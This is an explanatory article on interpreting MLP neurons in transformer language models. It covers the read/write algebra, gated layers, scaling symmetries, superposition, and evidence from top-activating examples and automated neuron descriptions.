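# Reading MLP neurons as concept detectors and concept writers in language models

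## How an MLP layer reads from and writes to the residual stream

Transformer language models such as GPT and Llama predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Many papers call MLP layers feed-forward layers. They hold roughly two thirds of a typical model's parameters, and each contains thousands of units called neurons. On a common interpretation, a neuron's input weights detect a concept at the current position, and its output weights add a concept in response. If that held across a whole model, a researcher could learn much of what the model has stored by inspecting its weights, without running it on any text. Part of this interpretation follows from algebra, and the rest is a hypothesis about what trained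 networks look like.

### From tokens to logits

The model first replaces every token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The smallest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The model then keeps one vector per position, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is just the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In their terms, a layer "reads" from the stream simply by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding the result of a second multiplication.

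The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, follows the last layer. It turns the final stream vector into one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each logit is the dot product of the final stream vector and that token's row, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A dot product is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions.

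The dot product also defines a "concept direction". *Week 2*, a Northeastern University course page on controlling model behaviour, gives the usual formulation, in which a given concept has a direction whose dot product with the model's internal vector measures how strongly the concept is present. This is a hypothesis about trained models, and the algebra of the MLP layer does not depend on it.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

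Let x be the vector that enters an MLP layer at one position. Neuron i has a read vector w_in,i with as many entries as x, a single number b_i as its bias, and a write vector w_out,i, again with as many entries as x. The layer first computes the neuron's activation:

a_i(x) = σ(w_in,i · x + b_i)

Here σ is a simple non-linear function. The classic choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function with much the same shape. The read vectors are the rows of a matrix W_in, called the up-projection, so the model computes all the dot products in one step by multiplying W_in by x.

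A second matrix, the down-projection W_out, then multiplies the list of activations. Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to scaling each column of the matrix by the matching entry of the vector and adding up the scaled columns. The columns of W_out are the write vectors, so

MLP(x) = Σ a_i(x) w_out,i

where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. Some models also add an output bias, which is the same for every input. The model adds the total to the residual stream. Nothing in the derivation is approximate, and it pins down what a neuron can do: on every input it contributes the same fixed vector, and only the multiplier changes.

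Transformers normally rescale the residual stream before an MLP reads it, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of this step is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The rest is division by a single number for each position, which changes how strongly all the neurons respond at that position but not which directions they respond to. In the formulas above, x is the normalised vector, while the MLP's output is added to the stream itself.

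### Gated layers

Most recent open models use a different MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers in which every neuron has a second read vector and its activation is a product of two terms. In the variant that caught on, SwiGLU, the activation is

a_i(x) = Swish(w_gate,i · x) × (w_in,i · x)

with Swish(z) equal to z times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. For large positive z the result is close to z, for large negative z it is close to zero, and in between it dips slightly below zero. The related GEGLU puts GELU in the place of Swish. The output of the layer is still Σ a_i(x) w_out,i, so the decomposition into neurons survives intact.

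Gating spread because it improves prediction. In Shazeer's test, log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. The gated layers did better even though they had 2,048 neurons each instead of 3,072, a reduction that offset the parameters added by the third matrix. Shazeer gives no explanation for the improvement and credits "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted the design.

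The second read vector makes the sign of a gated neuron's write vector harder to interpret. A ReLU neuron either adds its write vector or does nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the activation is strongly negative when the gate term is strongly positive and the linear term is strongly negative. They also note that flipping the signs of both w_in,i and w_out,i leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. The sign of the write vector therefore has no meaning by itself, and whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a concept also depends on the read vectors.

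### Keys and values

The idea that one set of weights matches the input and another set supplies the response came from work on artificial memory. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) described a question-answering network that stored each sentence as a pair of vectors. The network turned a question into a query vector, took its dot product with the first vector of each pair, and applied softmax to get weights that sum to one. Its response was the sum of the second vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

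Four years later, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) observed in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* that a transformer's MLP layer has nearly this form. Replacing ReLU with softmax and dropping the biases turns the read vectors into keys and the write vectors into values. Based on this, they removed the MLP layers and gave the attention layers extra key-value pairs that do not depend on the text, without hurting performance.

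*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) argues that the unmodified transformer architecture already emulates a key-value memory. The remaining difference is that an MLP layer has no softmax. Softmax divides a fixed total among the memories, so a larger weight on one leaves less for the others. A neuron's activation in an MLP layer doesn't depend on the other neurons in that layer, so any number of them can contribute at once. The paper conjectures that each key captures "a particular pattern (or set of patterns)" in the preceding text, and that the matching value represents the tokens likely to come next. This is more cautious than the later slogan based on it, because it allows a key to capture several patterns and describes values in terms of next tokens, where later authors refer to concepts.

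Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) shifted the focus to concepts in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They combined the key-value picture with the residual stream of Elhage and colleagues, treated each term a_i(x) w_out,i as a separate "sub-update" to the stream, and proposed that write vectors often encode concepts such as "breakfast" or "pronouns". Gerstner and Schütze give the full two-sided version, in which a neuron detects a concept in the stream and writes one in response. They treat this version as an aid to intuition, and their weight measurements do not assume it.

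### Rows, columns and other names

Papers differ on whether a read vector is a row or a column of the input matrix, but only because their notation differs. Some write x as a column and put the matrix on its left (Wx), while others write x as a row and put the matrix on its right (xW). Switching between the two transposes the matrix, so its rows become columns. Notes from a single university course contain both conventions. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) describes the columns of the input matrix as pattern detectors, while Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* identifies a neuron with a row.

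The convention from here on is that of Elhage and colleagues: rows of the up-projection read, columns of the down-projection write.

| | Read vector | Gate vector | Write vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | row of W_I | none | column of W_O |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2019) | key, row of V | none | value, column of U |
| Geva and colleagues (2020) | key, row of K | none | value, row of V |
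| Shazeer | column of V | column of W | row of W₂ |
| Gerstner and Schütze | w_in | w_gate | w_out |
| Typical model code | up_proj | gate_proj | down_proj |

The letter V alone stands for three different things in the table. Geva and colleagues (2022) call the values columns of a matrix, but the shape they state for it makes the values rows. A reliable check is to count a vector's entries, since a neuron's read and write vectors must be as long as the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, that length is 768. A vector with 3,072 entries has one entry for each neuron in the layer, so it doesn't belong to any single neuron. Model code usually stores each neuron's read vector as a row. For example, *The Feed-Forward Network*, an online study guide, lists a gate matrix with 14,336 rows, one for each neuron, and 4,096 columns.

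The name "up-projection" is also ambiguous. It refers to the matrix that feeds the non-linear function in a plain MLP, but in a gated MLP the gate matrix does that and the matrix named Up-Proj supplies the linear term. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) shows this in its formulas. A gated neuron therefore has two vectors that could be considered its key.

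### An idealised neuron

*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the written version of a 3Blue1Brown video, illustrates this interpretation with an idealized example. Suppose three perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream represent the first name Michael, the last name Jordan and the sport of basketball. Suppose also that a concept is present when the vector at a token's position has a dot product of one with the concept's direction, and absent when the dot product is zero. An earlier attention layer has carried "Michael" forward to the position of the token "Jordan", so the vector there holds both names.

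For example, a neuron might have the read vector Michael + Jordan, a bias of −1 and the write vector basketball. Its activation is easy to compute because the dot product with a sum of two directions is the sum of the two dot products.

| Name in the stream | Dot product | After the bias | Activation (ReLU) | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 | basketball |
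| Michael Phelps | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| neither name | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

The neuron acts as a logical AND on the two names. Without the bias, Michael Phelps would receive half as much of the basketball direction as Michael Jordan. Without ReLU, the neuron would subtract the basketball direction from every position that mentioned neither name. The write vector could also carry other associations at the same time, and Sanderson and Sun suggest the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

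This result depends on the example's assumptions. The example ignores dot products greater than one, but if "Michael" were present with strength 2 and "Jordan" were absent, the activation would still be 1, and the neuron would write basketball just as it does for Michael Jordan. With GELU instead of ReLU, the activation would be about 0.84 when both names are present and about −0.16 when neither is, so the neuron would subtract a little of the basketball direction on unrelated text. A SwiGLU neuron can work without a bias. If its gate vector is the Michael direction and its linear read vector is the Jordan direction, the product is about 0.73 when both are present and zero when either is missing.

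### Three separate claims

The Michael Jordan neuron is easy to understand because it combines three properties that discussions of neurons often treat as one.

Every neuron in an MLP layer of the forms above contributes one term to an exact sum, even if the layer is untrained and its weights are random. The sum specifies how a neuron contributes to the residual stream, but not what, if anything, that contribution means.

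The neuron also represents one concept on its input side and one on its output side. Whether real neurons do this is an empirical question. Elhage and colleagues reported limited success in early attempts to find interpretable neurons, and Sanderson and Sun warn that single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature. A neuron is called polysemantic if it responds to or writes several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it has only one. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

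Finally, a neuron's concepts can be read from its weights. This is easy in the example because the directions came with labels, but a real read vector is a list of several hundred or several thousand unlabelled numbers. The unembedding gives a rough way to label write vectors, since it links directions to tokens, but there is no equally direct way to label read vectors. Geva and colleagues looked for patterns in the passages that activated each key most, and used the weights only to interpret the values. Such passages can show that a neuron responds to one concept even if its read vector can't be interpreted. A write vector can also be easy to interpret and still promote two unrelated groups of words.

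Legibility matters because models have so many neurons. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from 2024, has 32 layers of 14,336, or 458,752, and GPT-3 has about 4.7 million. In the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues, human annotators needed 8.5 minutes on average to label one write vector. At that pace, labeling every write vector would take about 5,200 hours for the smallest GPT-2 and about 65,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, even with the vectors already converted into lists of tokens.

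## What the mathematics guarantees and what superposition undermines

Neurons are worth studying mainly because the non-linear function σ acts on each neuron's value separately. Being able to write a layer's output as an exact sum over neurons is a weaker reason, since there are endless ways to write that output as a sum. The function σ determines which units the layer has, but not their scales or, in some cases, their signs, and it does not ensure that each unit represents only one concept.

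### Why neurons are the natural units

Without the nonlinearity σ, an MLP layer would output W_out W_in x. Inserting an invertible matrix M and its inverse between the two weight matrices would give W_out M⁻¹ M W_in x, which is the same output for every input x. The rows of M W_in would be new read vectors, and the columns of W_out M⁻¹ would be new write vectors. Each choice of M would produce a different set of "neurons", with no reason to favour one set over another.

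The function σ prevents this. Suppose two ReLU neurons have dot products of 1 and −1, so their activations are 1 and 0. Rotating the pair (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The second neuron now contributes −1 instead of 0, so the rotated layer computes a different function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that only two kinds of linear change are compatible with ReLU: reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) states that for GELU and the sigmoid function too, any permitted change is at most a reordering combined with a separate scaling of each neuron.

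*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes those axes special, and reserves the word "neuron" for such axes. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Apart from details of layer normalisation, rotating the stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's predictions unchanged. A single entry of a read or write vector therefore means nothing by itself.

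A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron stands for a concept, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee that the neuron does. Having a privileged basis does seem to matter in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer neuron activations than entries of the MLP's output vector. They hypothesize that this is because only the activations have a privileged basis.

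### Scales and signs that the function leaves open

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z). Multiplying a ReLU neuron's read vector and bias by c therefore multiplies its activation by c, and dividing the write vector by c cancels the change. The Michael Jordan neuron, for example, would do the same thing with a read vector ten times as long, a bias of −10 instead of −1 and a write vector a tenth as long. Ranking ReLU neurons by write vector length or activation size therefore depends on a scale that the layer's function doesn't determine. Ranking them by the product of the read and write vectors' lengths is safer, because c cancels.

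GELU lacks this rescaling property, so *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) excludes GELU layers from its list of exact rescalings. In the GELU version of the Michael Jordan neuron, when both names are present, doubling the read vector and bias and halving the write vector would have the same effect as raising the activation from 0.84 to 0.98. GPT-2 uses GELU, so the length of a neuron's read vector affects its output in a way that rescaling the write vector can't cancel.

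According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), multiplying a single SwiGLU neuron's w_in by c and dividing its w_out by c leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged on every input. The gate vector has to stay the same because Swish doesn't scale in proportion to its input, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out. The factor c can be negative because the linear term, which contains w_in, doesn't pass through a non-linear function. Setting c to −1 gives the sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze describe. A plain MLP would allow this flip only if σ(−z) were equal to −σ(z), according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), and neither ReLU nor GELU meets that condition.

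| Neuron | Change that leaves its contribution identical | Quantities that survive the change |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | read vector and bias × c, write vector ÷ c, with c > 0 | both directions with their signs; the product of the two lengths |
| GELU | none of this kind | both directions and both lengths |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU | linear read vector × c, write vector ÷ c, with c positive or negative | the gate vector; the dot product of the linear read vector and the write vector |

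Gradients don't determine a gated neuron's scale either. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that rescaling changes the gradients of the two weight vectors in opposite proportions, so an importance score based on only one of those gradients changes even though the function stays the same.

### Clean concepts from mixed neurons

A write vector may not match any concept that the layer writes, even when its sign and scale are settled. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors that represent two concepts. Suppose neuron 1 has write vector 0.8a + 0.6b and neuron 2 has write vector 0.6a − 0.8b.

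| Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 | Sum added to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | (0.64 + 0.36)a + (0.48 − 0.48)b = a |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | (0.48 − 0.48)a + (0.36 + 0.64)b = b |

The layer writes exactly a in one case and exactly b in the other, although neither neuron's write vector equals a or b. Someone inspecting only neuron 1 would find that its write vector has a cosine of 0.8 with a and might label it the "a" neuron, but it is also active whenever the layer writes b.

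The second row needs a negative activation, which a ReLU neuron can't produce. With ReLU, the layer could write b only by using another neuron, for example one with the write vector −0.6a + 0.8b and an activation of 0.8. Gated neurons can have negative activations. Suppose two perpendicular input concepts A and B are in the stream at strength 1 when present, and the linear read vectors are 0.8A + 0.6B and 0.6A − 0.8B. If both gate terms equal 1, input A produces the first row of the table and input B the second. Two clean neurons, one that turns A into a and one that turns B into b, would compute the same function. The argument for a privileged basis fails for any two neurons with the same gate vector, because the non-linearity affects both in the same way.

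This example has as many neurons as concepts, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the mixing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a similar rotation to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, lists such a rotation as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The other two are non-linear representations of concepts and compositional codes that don't consist of separate features.

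### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition is a way for a network to represent more concepts, which most papers on the subject call "features", than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but for a fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can use these extra directions if it can function with some overlap between them.

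To see when training produces this arrangement, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of concept values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. A linear network kept as many of the most important concepts as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. A network with ReLU on its output did the same when every concept was always active. When concepts were rarely active, it kept more of them than it had dimensions, at first by representing pairs of concepts with opposite directions.

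Shi and colleagues work out the simplest case. Two concepts, each 0 or 1, are stored in a single number h, the first concept minus the second. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, except when both concepts are active and cancel out. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on average once in 10,000 inputs, and the reconstruction explains about 99% of each concept's variance. The best linear readout would explain only half, however rare the concepts are. Their definition of superposition therefore requires both overlapping directions and a decoder that can recover the concepts to a stated accuracy.

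Superposition can occur both in an MLP layer's neurons and in the residual stream they write to. If the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in representing several. The residual stream can also hold more concepts than it has dimensions, even if each neuron represents only one. For example, each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, but the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. If every neuron in a layer wrote a different concept, the directions for those concepts could not all be orthogonal.

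### The arithmetic of interference

Random directions provide a baseline for how much overlap to expect. In d dimensions, a unit vector's squared dot products with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. By symmetry, the squared dot product of two random unit vectors also averages 1/d. A typical dot product is therefore about 1/√d in size, which is 0.036 at d = 768 and 0.016 at d = 4,096.

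Suppose a neuron's read vector is exactly one concept's direction, and k other concepts are active at strength 1. Its dot product with the stream is the strength of its own concept plus k small overlaps. If the signs of these overlaps are random, they partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √(k/d). If they all had the same sign, the sum would be k/√d.

| Other active concepts (k), at d = 4,096 | Typical noise, √(k/d) | Noise if all overlaps align, k/√d |
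|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16 |

Noise from other active concepts can make some neurons fire because a layer has so many of them, even though typical noise from 100 concepts is small compared with the 1 that a neuron's own concept contributes. Suppose each of 14,336 neurons has a bias that makes it fire when its dot product exceeds 0.5, and the noise follows a normal distribution. With 50 active concepts, noise alone would make one neuron fire about every 23 token positions. With 100, it would make about ten neurons fire at every position.

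The last column helps explain a theorem that Shi and colleagues review. If a single linear map must recover every possible combination of k active concepts, the number of dimensions it needs grows almost as fast as the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts.

Overlap also affects the weights. At d = 4,096, a read vector has a cosine of about 0.016 with a typical unrelated concept, and the best match among a million random directions would reach nearly 0.08 by chance. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers such accidental connections a central problem for explaining a model as a whole, not just its behaviour on one input at a time.

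Trained directions are not random, so these figures are only a baseline. Concepts that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little interference, while those that often occur together may need more separation. Shi and colleagues also describe toy models in which overlap between related concepts improves the reconstruction of each.

### Computing with shared neurons

An MLP layer also has to compute new concepts from the ones it receives. The Michael Jordan neuron does this for one pair of inputs, but 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs, and giving each pair its own neuron would take 35 layers the size of Llama-3.1-8B's. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few concepts are active at a time.

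In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the concepts with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two concepts in its subset are active. To check whether Michael and Jordan are both active, you average the activations of all the neurons that read both.

For example, suppose there are 14,336 neurons and each has a 5% chance of reading any given concept. A typical neuron then reads 50 of the 1,000 concepts and fires for 1,225 different pairs. About 36 neurons read both Michael and Jordan, and the average activation of these neurons is 1 when only those two concepts are active. If Michael and Paris are active instead, only about 5% of the 36 neurons also read Paris, so the average is about 0.05. Each additional active concept adds another 0.05. With Michael and ten unrelated concepts active, the false reading is around 0.5, and the method starts to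 become unreliable.

The general theorem covers inputs that are in superposition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons it requires for all pairs of m concepts grows only as √m. But those factors can be huge. Shi and colleagues calculate that, in the theorem for inputs without superposition, the logarithmic term alone is about 25 billion for a million concepts, so the proofs give little guidance about models of realistic size.

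Hänni and colleagues also proved that sufficiently wide networks with random weights allow the same readout. A researcher could therefore find "Michael and Jordan" in a layer's activations even if the network had never learned that concept and no later layer used it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a limit on this sharing. A network with B bits of parameters can compute at most 2^B different functions. If it can be set up to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, it needs a different parameter setting for each list, which takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A network with n neurons in each of a few layers has on the order of n² weights, so at fixed precision it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n new concepts, although the same neurons could store exponentially many. Shi and colleagues explain that Hänni and colleagues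 need fewer neurons than this limit seems to allow because their network computes one fixed list, the ANDs of all pairs, rather than any possible list.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit. For inputs that feed into few ANDs, they assign each AND its own random set of neurons and connect both its inputs to that set. The sets overlap, but any two share only a few neurons.

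Under both designs, a single neuron should fire for many unrelated combinations of concepts, and its read vector should be a sum of many concept directions. In the example with 50 concepts per neuron, the read vector's cosine with each direction would be about 0.14 if the directions were perpendicular, above the chance level of 0.08. The write vector would be harder to read. If the layer wrote a separate concept for each of the 1,225 pairs, its cosine with each would be only about 0.03, well within the range of chance matches. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to split mixed weight vectors like these into single concepts. Removing the neuron would lower the Michael Jordan reading by only about 1/36.

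These predictions rest on the strong assumptions that concepts are either present or absent, that few are active at once, and that a linear readout can recover each of them with a small error. Hänni and colleagues doubt that all real features are sparse or binary, and they concede that their whole way of looking at the problem "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

### What small trained networks learn

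A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, tested this on a network with 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the network had to learn to detect whether both inputs were true in at least one pair. There were enough neurons to give each pair two of its own, but training produced overlapping sets. For instance, the pair of inputs 3 and 11 used six neurons, and one of them, neuron 4, also responded to three other pairs.

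Neuron 4 responds about as strongly when inputs 3 and 4 are true as when inputs 3 and 11 are true, even though inputs 3 and 4 are not one of the eight pairs. The network can still distinguish the two cases because inputs 3 and 4 share only two positive neurons, while inputs 3 and 11 share six. A neuron with a negative output weight offsets the remaining false signal. Adler and colleagues suspect that the network ended up with polysemantic neurons because overlapping solutions far outnumber clean ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping one.

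They could still read the formula from the input weights alone. For each input, they took the absolute values of its weights to all the neurons and found the other input with the most similar pattern. Given enough training data, this recovered nearly every pair. The weights of the whole layer therefore revealed the formula, even though single neurons were ambiguous. However, they knew which input each column of the weight matrix belonged to, an advantage the method would not have in a language model.

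In larger tests with four-input ANDs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, errors began to build up once there were as many ANDs as neurons. The theory allows the number of ANDs to grow much faster, as n²/log n, although the task was also harder than the pairwise one.

Another series of experiments, which Shi and colleagues review, shows how much the training objective matters. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple non-linear functions, and it did better than a network that computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage disappeared when they removed an unintended linear mixing of the inputs from the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the corrected task with different loss functions. With squared error, the network computed only half of the functions. With the fourth power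 of the error, which penalises a few large mistakes more than many small ones, it spread each function over five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 functions.

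## What makes a neuron fire: evidence from activating inputs

The most direct way to find out whether a neuron represents a concept is to collect the texts that activate it most. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token position, and reads the passages where it is highest. If they share a property, such as ending with a time of day, that property becomes the neuron's label. The weakness of this method is that a label based on a few extreme passages may not describe the rest of the neuron's behavior.

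### Patterns in the strongest triggers

Geva and colleagues used this method to test their key-value interpretation. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. They picked 160 neurons, ten at random from each layer, and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and noted any pattern that at least three of them shared. The student also classified each pattern as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic).

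Every neuron had at least one pattern, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For instance, the top prefixes of one layer-1 neuron all ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to passages that were about television shows but had no wording in common. A test that didn't rely on human judgement supported this difference between layers. Deleting the last token from the top prefixes of 1,600 neurons changed activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

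This supports Geva and colleagues' claim that keys detect patterns, but the annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which counts against each neuron detecting a single concept. Some of these patterns may be parts of one concept. For example, one layer-6 neuron responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", so it may compute a conjunction, as the Michael Jordan neuron does. Even so, between a fifth and a third of the prefixes fitted no pattern.

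The design also relied on the assumption that three matching prefixes out of 25 would rarely occur by chance. Soon afterwards, a study of another model measured how often people find patterns in random text.

### How the dataset shapes the apparent concept

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, a Google language model that reads a whole sentence at once. BERT's final layer produces a 768-number vector for a special token at the start of the sentence, and they called each number in it a neuron. They ranked 624,712 sentences from four collections by the value of each neuron.

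The top sentences for entry 221 followed a different pattern in each of three text collections. Those from the question site Quora all asked what a song was about, which seemed to give the entry an obvious meaning. But those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across all four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

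Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set contained top examples or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the sets of random sentences, using the same minimum of three matching examples as Geva and colleagues. Top examples did much better than random sentences. But the top examples for random directions did as well as those for neurons, so a clear pattern among top examples is not evidence that the model uses that direction.

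Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the most extreme sentences along a given direction come from a different region for each collection. Sentences that lie close together also tend to resemble each other, so the top ten can share a topic even if the topic does not become more common along that direction. Outliers also contribute to the illusion. The most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion.

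Top examples also leave out moderate activations. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so an average neuron was active on at least a tenth of positions, or roughly ten million in the training text. The annotators saw only 25 of those positions. A neuron that responded most strongly to television shows could also respond half as strongly to a dozen other topics, where it would still add half as much of its write vector to the stream.

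Examining the full range of activations can reveal patterns that the top examples miss. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs in any one collection. It happened for 23–30% of pairs in single collections and for 1.9% in all four at once. The latter figure is also far above chance, because the pattern would have to occur by coincidence in every collection. The words were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "if", which few people would think to name after reading ten top examples about songs. So the entries carried some stable information, though it was rarely what the top examples suggested.

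It is not surprising that random directions did as well as individual entries of BERT's output vector, because those entries lack the privileged basis that MLP neurons have. The same comparison could turn out differently inside an MLP layer, but the warning about relying on one dataset still applies. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses this concern for MLP neurons that promote one particular next token. The top prompts for these neurons came from at least two sources within the Pile, a mixed collection of text, and the paper argues that such neurons should behave more consistently than others. It concedes that the illusion could still occur, and it leaves activations below the top range for later work.

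### Automated descriptions and their scores

Reading examples by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that most activated a neuron, with the activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the description and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 means a perfect match up to scale and 0 means no linear relationship.

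Most scores were low. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI wrote in its summary of the work that most of these were "not very interesting". Scores also fell in later layers and in larger models. Bills and colleagues then searched layer 10 for directions that would be easier to describe, adjusting each direction to raise its score. The resulting directions averaged 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The search optimised the score, so the gap overstates the difference, but it suggests that the neurons were harder to describe than some other directions in the layer.

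Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce did much better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical or context-specific words scored 0.04, while one listing word fragments such as "ab" and "stab" scored 0.86. Because the model's neurons are gated, the team described their most positive and most negative activations separately. One neuron was strongly positive on mentions of the east and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. Describing every neuron in the model cost about $21,000.

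| Model and author of the descriptions | Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 | GPT-4, prompted | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, automated | Llama 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, human expert | Llama 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, automated | Llama 70B, prompted | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, human expert | Llama 70B, prompted | 0.34 |

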